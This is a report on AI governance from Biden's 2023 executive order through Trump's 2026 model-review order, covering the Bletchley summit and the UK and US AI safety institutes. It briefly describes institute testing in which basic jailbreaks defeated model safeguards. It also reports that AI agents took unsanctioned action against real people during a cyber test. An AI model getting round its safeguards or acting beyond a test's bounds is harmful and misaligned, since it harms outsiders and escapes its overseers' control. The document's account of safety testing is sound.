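Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to the legal database Counsel Stack, the revocation is in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, the 59th item on a list of cancelled Biden policies.

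Cancelling Biden's order did not automatically cancel what agencies had done under it. In a second order on 23 January (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told his science, AI and national security advisers to review all the policies, regulations and other actions that had followed from Biden's order. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* calls this a 180-day review, but the order requires the review "immediately" and sets the 180-day deadline for a new AI strategy. According to the Council, the administration argued that Biden's order had burdened American companies too heavily or reflected ideological bias.

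The strategy, America's AI Action Plan, came out on 23 July 2025. It contained 103 recommendations and presented AI as a race for "global dominance". One recommendation, as the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse explains, was for NIST to revise the framework on which the magazine had based its forecast, including by removing references to climate change. The government kept the framework but wanted it to cover fewer risks.

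The plan also tried to discourage states from regulating AI by putting some of their funding at risk. Republicans had put a moratorium on state AI rules into an early version of that summer's tax bill, but the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove it. According to *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, the plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and to limit the money if those rules might make it less effective. Risse points out that the plan never defined which rules counted as "burdensome". A state could not know in advance which laws would cost it money, and that uncertainty might deter legislators.

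A year later, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* found progress on most of the recommendations, much of it administrative. Work on infrastructure, energy, government purchasing and exports was still under way.

In December 2025 Trump went further and signed an order aimed at limiting states' AI laws. Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had all opposed state regulation because differing laws would make compliance difficult, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The complaint has some merit, but a national law would also solve the problem, and Congress had not passed one. A president also can't repeal a state law by executive order. The federal government can challenge the law in court or withhold money, and both take time.

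SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful models, keeps one part of Biden's order, the threshold of 10^26 operations.

### The order of June 2026

By May 2026 the administration that had scrapped Biden's reporting rule was preparing an executive order asking for early access to new models. Many people in Washington thought Trump was almost certain to sign it, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Trump then backed out, saying that the United States might lose its lead in AI. Fortune attributes his change of mind to technology executives. It also notes that they disagreed with most of the public, since polls showed that most Americans, including most Republicans, feared what AI would do to jobs.

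The delay lasted only a few weeks. KNKX's *Trump signs order requesting AI companies submit products for government review* (2026) reported that Trump signed an order on 2 June asking companies to submit new models to the government before release. Most of the rest of the order concerns cybersecurity. Newstex's *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* describes binding instructions to strengthen the government's own networks and a Treasury clearinghouse that will work with companies to find and patch software flaws.

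| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | At first, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Those that qualify under a classified benchmarking process, which agencies have to develop |
| What the government receives | Reports on training, security and test results | The model, for review |
| When | Throughout development | Up to 30 days before release |
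| Is it compulsory? | Yes, under the Defense Production Act | No |

The government could learn more about a particular model under Trump's order, because officials can examine the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account of its own tests. But a company can refuse, and companies with the most to hide have the most reason to. Outsiders will also find it much harder to tell which companies should have submitted a model and did not, because the benchmark is classified. Biden's threshold was public, so a journalist or researcher could estimate whether a model was above it.

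## How it covered the UK summit and the AI safety institutes

On 1 and 2 November 2023, politicians, researchers and company executives met at Bletchley Park, a former codebreaking base near London, for the first international summit on AI safety. MIT Technology Review does not seem to have published an article devoted to the summit or to the testing institutes that Britain and the United States announced that week.

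The best evidence for this gap is Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023), a newsletter from a British group that campaigns for the public to have more say over data. It linked to dozens of articles about the summit, including some from the American magazines Wired, The Atlantic and TIME. The only piece from MIT Technology Review was about the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and it was listed under news unrelated to the summit. However, the digest's editors could easily have missed a short item in The Algorithm or The Technocrat, and their list dates from 16 November 2023, too early to show what the magazine later wrote about the institutes.

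The magazine mentioned the summit in passing. In *Three things to know about the White House's executive order on AI*, Ryan-Mosley and Heikkilä noted that Biden had issued the order two days before the summit began and was trying to position the United States as the leader on AI policy. Anu Bradford told them that the order would set the tone at Bletchley.

Two months later, the January 2024 forecast, in the version that Boston Global Forum republished, reviewed the main policy events of 2023 in Europe, the United States and China without mentioning the summit. It said readers would hear "a lot" about the new US institute. It mentioned Britain only as a country that did not intend to regulate AI in the short term, and did not mention the British institute.

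That was accurate but left out half of British policy. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes Britain as less cautious than the EU but more willing than the United States to deal with AI's risks. Britain set up a body to test the most advanced models while leaving their development unregulated.

### What the summit produced

The summit's main document was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed on the opening day. James and Suleiman (2023) reported for Reuters, in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, that the United States and China were among them. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, the signatories affirm that developers of unusually powerful AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring its safety, including through testing. They also "encourage"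 developers to be open about their plans for dealing with dangerous abilities, but neither statement creates a legal duty.

The Bletchley Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic" harm from deliberate misuse or loss of control of AI, but does not mention human extinction. One commentator, in *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, graded the wording "maybe B+" and was more impressed by the number and importance of the signatories.

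On the summit's second day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that AI companies would give governments early access to their models for testing. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, noted that the announcement had few details. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) lists China as a signatory of this commitment, but it has probably confused the commitment with the Bletchley Declaration, which China did sign.

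The summit also set up a scientific panel under Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, to report on the state of AI safety. The governments planned further meetings in South Korea and France.

Shortly before the summit, the British government published 42 recommended practices for developers of advanced AI, and a group of researchers quickly checked the six biggest companies against them. One of the researchers wrote for the University of Cambridge that no company met all the standards. None had prepared responses to worst-case scenarios or let outsiders examine its training data.

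### How an institute tests a model

Governments wanted their own testers because ChatGPT had caught them unprepared. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) opens by calling ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". According to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, governments often need time to gather information before they regulate a new technology. Companies could provide that information, but they have an interest in finding their own products safe. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) presents avoiding that conflict of interest as the British institute's purpose.

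An institute can test a model already on the market much as any customer could, but it needs the developer's consent to test one before release. The UK government formed its institute from an existing taskforce, and its *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* lists Google DeepMind as a partner from the start.

The US institute signed formal agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. It had modest means, with a first budget of $10 million and a consortium of more than 280 organisations to draw on, according to the wiki article *US AI Safety Institute*. In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, its director, Elizabeth Kelly, told CSIS that the job was to build something like a "nimble startup" inside the government. The American and British institutes then tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together,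 the first joint evaluation by the two governments.

**Tests.** In April 2024 the British institute, now the AI Security Institute, tested several publicly available language models in four areas:

- cyber: whether a model can help someone attack computer systems
- chemistry and biology: whether it can supply knowledge that would help someone make a weapon
- safeguards: whether users can get round the limits its developer has set
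- autonomy: how much it can do when it acts by itself

The testers found that models could provide some potentially harmful knowledge but struggled in other areas. Even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, defeated the safeguards.

A model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so testers have to repeat each task. If a model breaks into a practice network in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. With 300 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range narrows to about 27 to 33 percent, but the test costs a hundred times as much to run. In 2026 the AI Security Institute released a tool called optstop that keeps repeating the tasks with uncertain results and stops once an estimate is precise enough.

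Britain's AI Security Institute shares its findings with the developer, which can use them to make the model safer before release. It also informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments. The public learns only what the institute decides to publish. When it reported its April 2024 results, the institute said it had also tested another model before release, but it did not name the model and promised to share more "in due course". That discretion encourages companies to cooperate, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company acted on a warning.

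The US institute cannot block a release. If its testers found that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, they could only warn the company and the rest of the government. The company also decides when to hand over the model, which determines how long the testers have to examine it. An institute that complains publicly about too little time or access risks losing the access it has.

### Present harms and the most advanced models

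The magazine's policy reporters wrote mostly about harm that AI was already causing. Heikkilä's 2022 guide to the AI Act used examples such as wrongful arrests to argue for regulation. Five months before the summit, Ryan-Mosley addressed AI's risks directly in an issue of The Technocrat, *It's time to talk about the real AI risks* (2023).

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Bengio and other well-known figures had spent the previous weeks warning that AI might threaten humanity's existence. Ryan-Mosley had been following RightsCon, a digital rights conference in Costa Rica, and was surprised that its speakers had quite different worries. The newsletter lists misinformation, biased systems and the loss of privacy as three "clear, well-documented harms". One example is an algorithm that discriminates when scoring people's risk of welfare fraud.

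Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, told the conference that talk of existential risk was "a diversion tactic" by people who had invested billions in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch asked "Whose extinction?", since AI was already harming marginalised people. Ryan-Mosley summarised the warnings about extinction but quoted nobody defending them, and the headline shows that the newsletter favoured the critics.

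Gebru's charge does not apply to everyone who gave the warning. Bengio is a university professor, and Geoffrey Hinton, whom Gebru singled out, had left Google. People with money at stake can also be right. Kaltheuner argues that governments have limited attention and that the people AI is harming now need some of it. Her point is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's motives.

Critics of the summit made much the same case. Connected by Data helped coordinate an open letter, signed by more than 100 people and organisations, asking the government to include communities and workers. A writer for PoliticsHome complained that the summit had given a platform to fears of a "Terminator-style rise of machines" while ignoring people whose social security was at risk from AI tools. US vice president Kamala Harris, in London that week, also urged more attention to near-term risks.

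The British Foreign Policy Group's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) goes further, calling present threats "conspicuous by their absence" from the Declaration. This is too harsh. Connected by Data, which had no reason to favour the government, noted that the Declaration began by recognising many existing harms and then turned to the most advanced models.

Sunak said the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity", Kinnard (2023) reported for the Associated Press. The AI Security Institute's *First AI Safety Summit* gives a more believable summary: leaders and companies agreed that the risks were significant and that testing was important.

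Some independent observers thought even this was worthwhile. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* accepts that the summit put long-term risks first but calls it "a substantive contribution" to the global governance of AI. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, took a similar view in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* but stressed that experts disagreed about existential risk. The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* says the summit produced agreement about the risks but warns that "concrete action remains elusive".

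The summit's defenders have the stronger case about the event itself, since a two-day meeting has to choose a subject and this one led to two testing bodies and a scientific panel. The critics are more convincing about British policy as a whole. When the government set out its plans for new laws the following week, a parliamentary committee criticised it for including none to regulate AI. An institute that tests whether language models can provide information about weapons did not help people wrongly accused of fraud because of a biased welfare algorithm.

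Government testing can also address present harms, as Ryan-Mosley and Heikkilä had shown in their explainer on Biden's order. They described a 2019 study in which NIST, later the parent body of the US institute, examined more than 200 facial recognition systems and found widespread racial bias, which can lead to wrongful arrests. Britain and the United States could have given their institutes this work too, but the summit was not convened to discuss it.

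### What became of the institutes

Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* explains that safety covers harm in general, including accidents, while security usually implies an attacker. It sees the new name as a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". The institute's work changed less than this suggests, because it had been testing for cyberattacks and weapons from early on, but the new name made it less likely to take on problems such as biased welfare algorithms.

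The Biden administration had announced the US institute separately from the executive order, so Trump's revocation of the order did not abolish it. In February 2025, however, Kelly left and NIST prepared for mass dismissals. According to *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*, staff expected the agency to cut 497 of its roughly 3,400 jobs. Fortune (2025) concluded that the institute was "effectively done for". That month, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit, a successor to Bletchley, that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable*.

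Fortune was wrong, because the Commerce Department kept the institute going as CAISI. When it announced the new name in June 2025, the department complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give CAISI early access to their models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. A few weeks later, Trump signed the order asking companies to submit new models for review.

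Platformer thought this looked much like the system under Biden. The closest precedent is the pair of agreements the US institute signed in 2024, because Biden's order had demanded reports on models rather than the models themselves. The government had dropped "safety" from the institute's name but was extending its original method to more companies.

The two bodies were still working together in mid-2026, when they assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading American models. That July the AI Security Institute reported on a Seoul meeting of an international network for testing advanced AI, much like the one the Carnegie Endowment had expected to come out of the Bletchley summit.

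Testing has its own risks. The British institute disclosed in 2026 that AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. Testing whether a model can attack computers is safe only if the model cannot reach computers outside the test.

CAISI's legal basis was still weak in the summer of 2026. Without a law establishing it, a future administration could close it as easily as the current one had renamed it. A draft bill by two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would establish it in law with $100 million a year, ten times the institute's first budget. The bill would also have CAISI license private auditors, and developers of the most advanced models would have to hire them for regular checks. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praised these audits but doubted the bill would pass.
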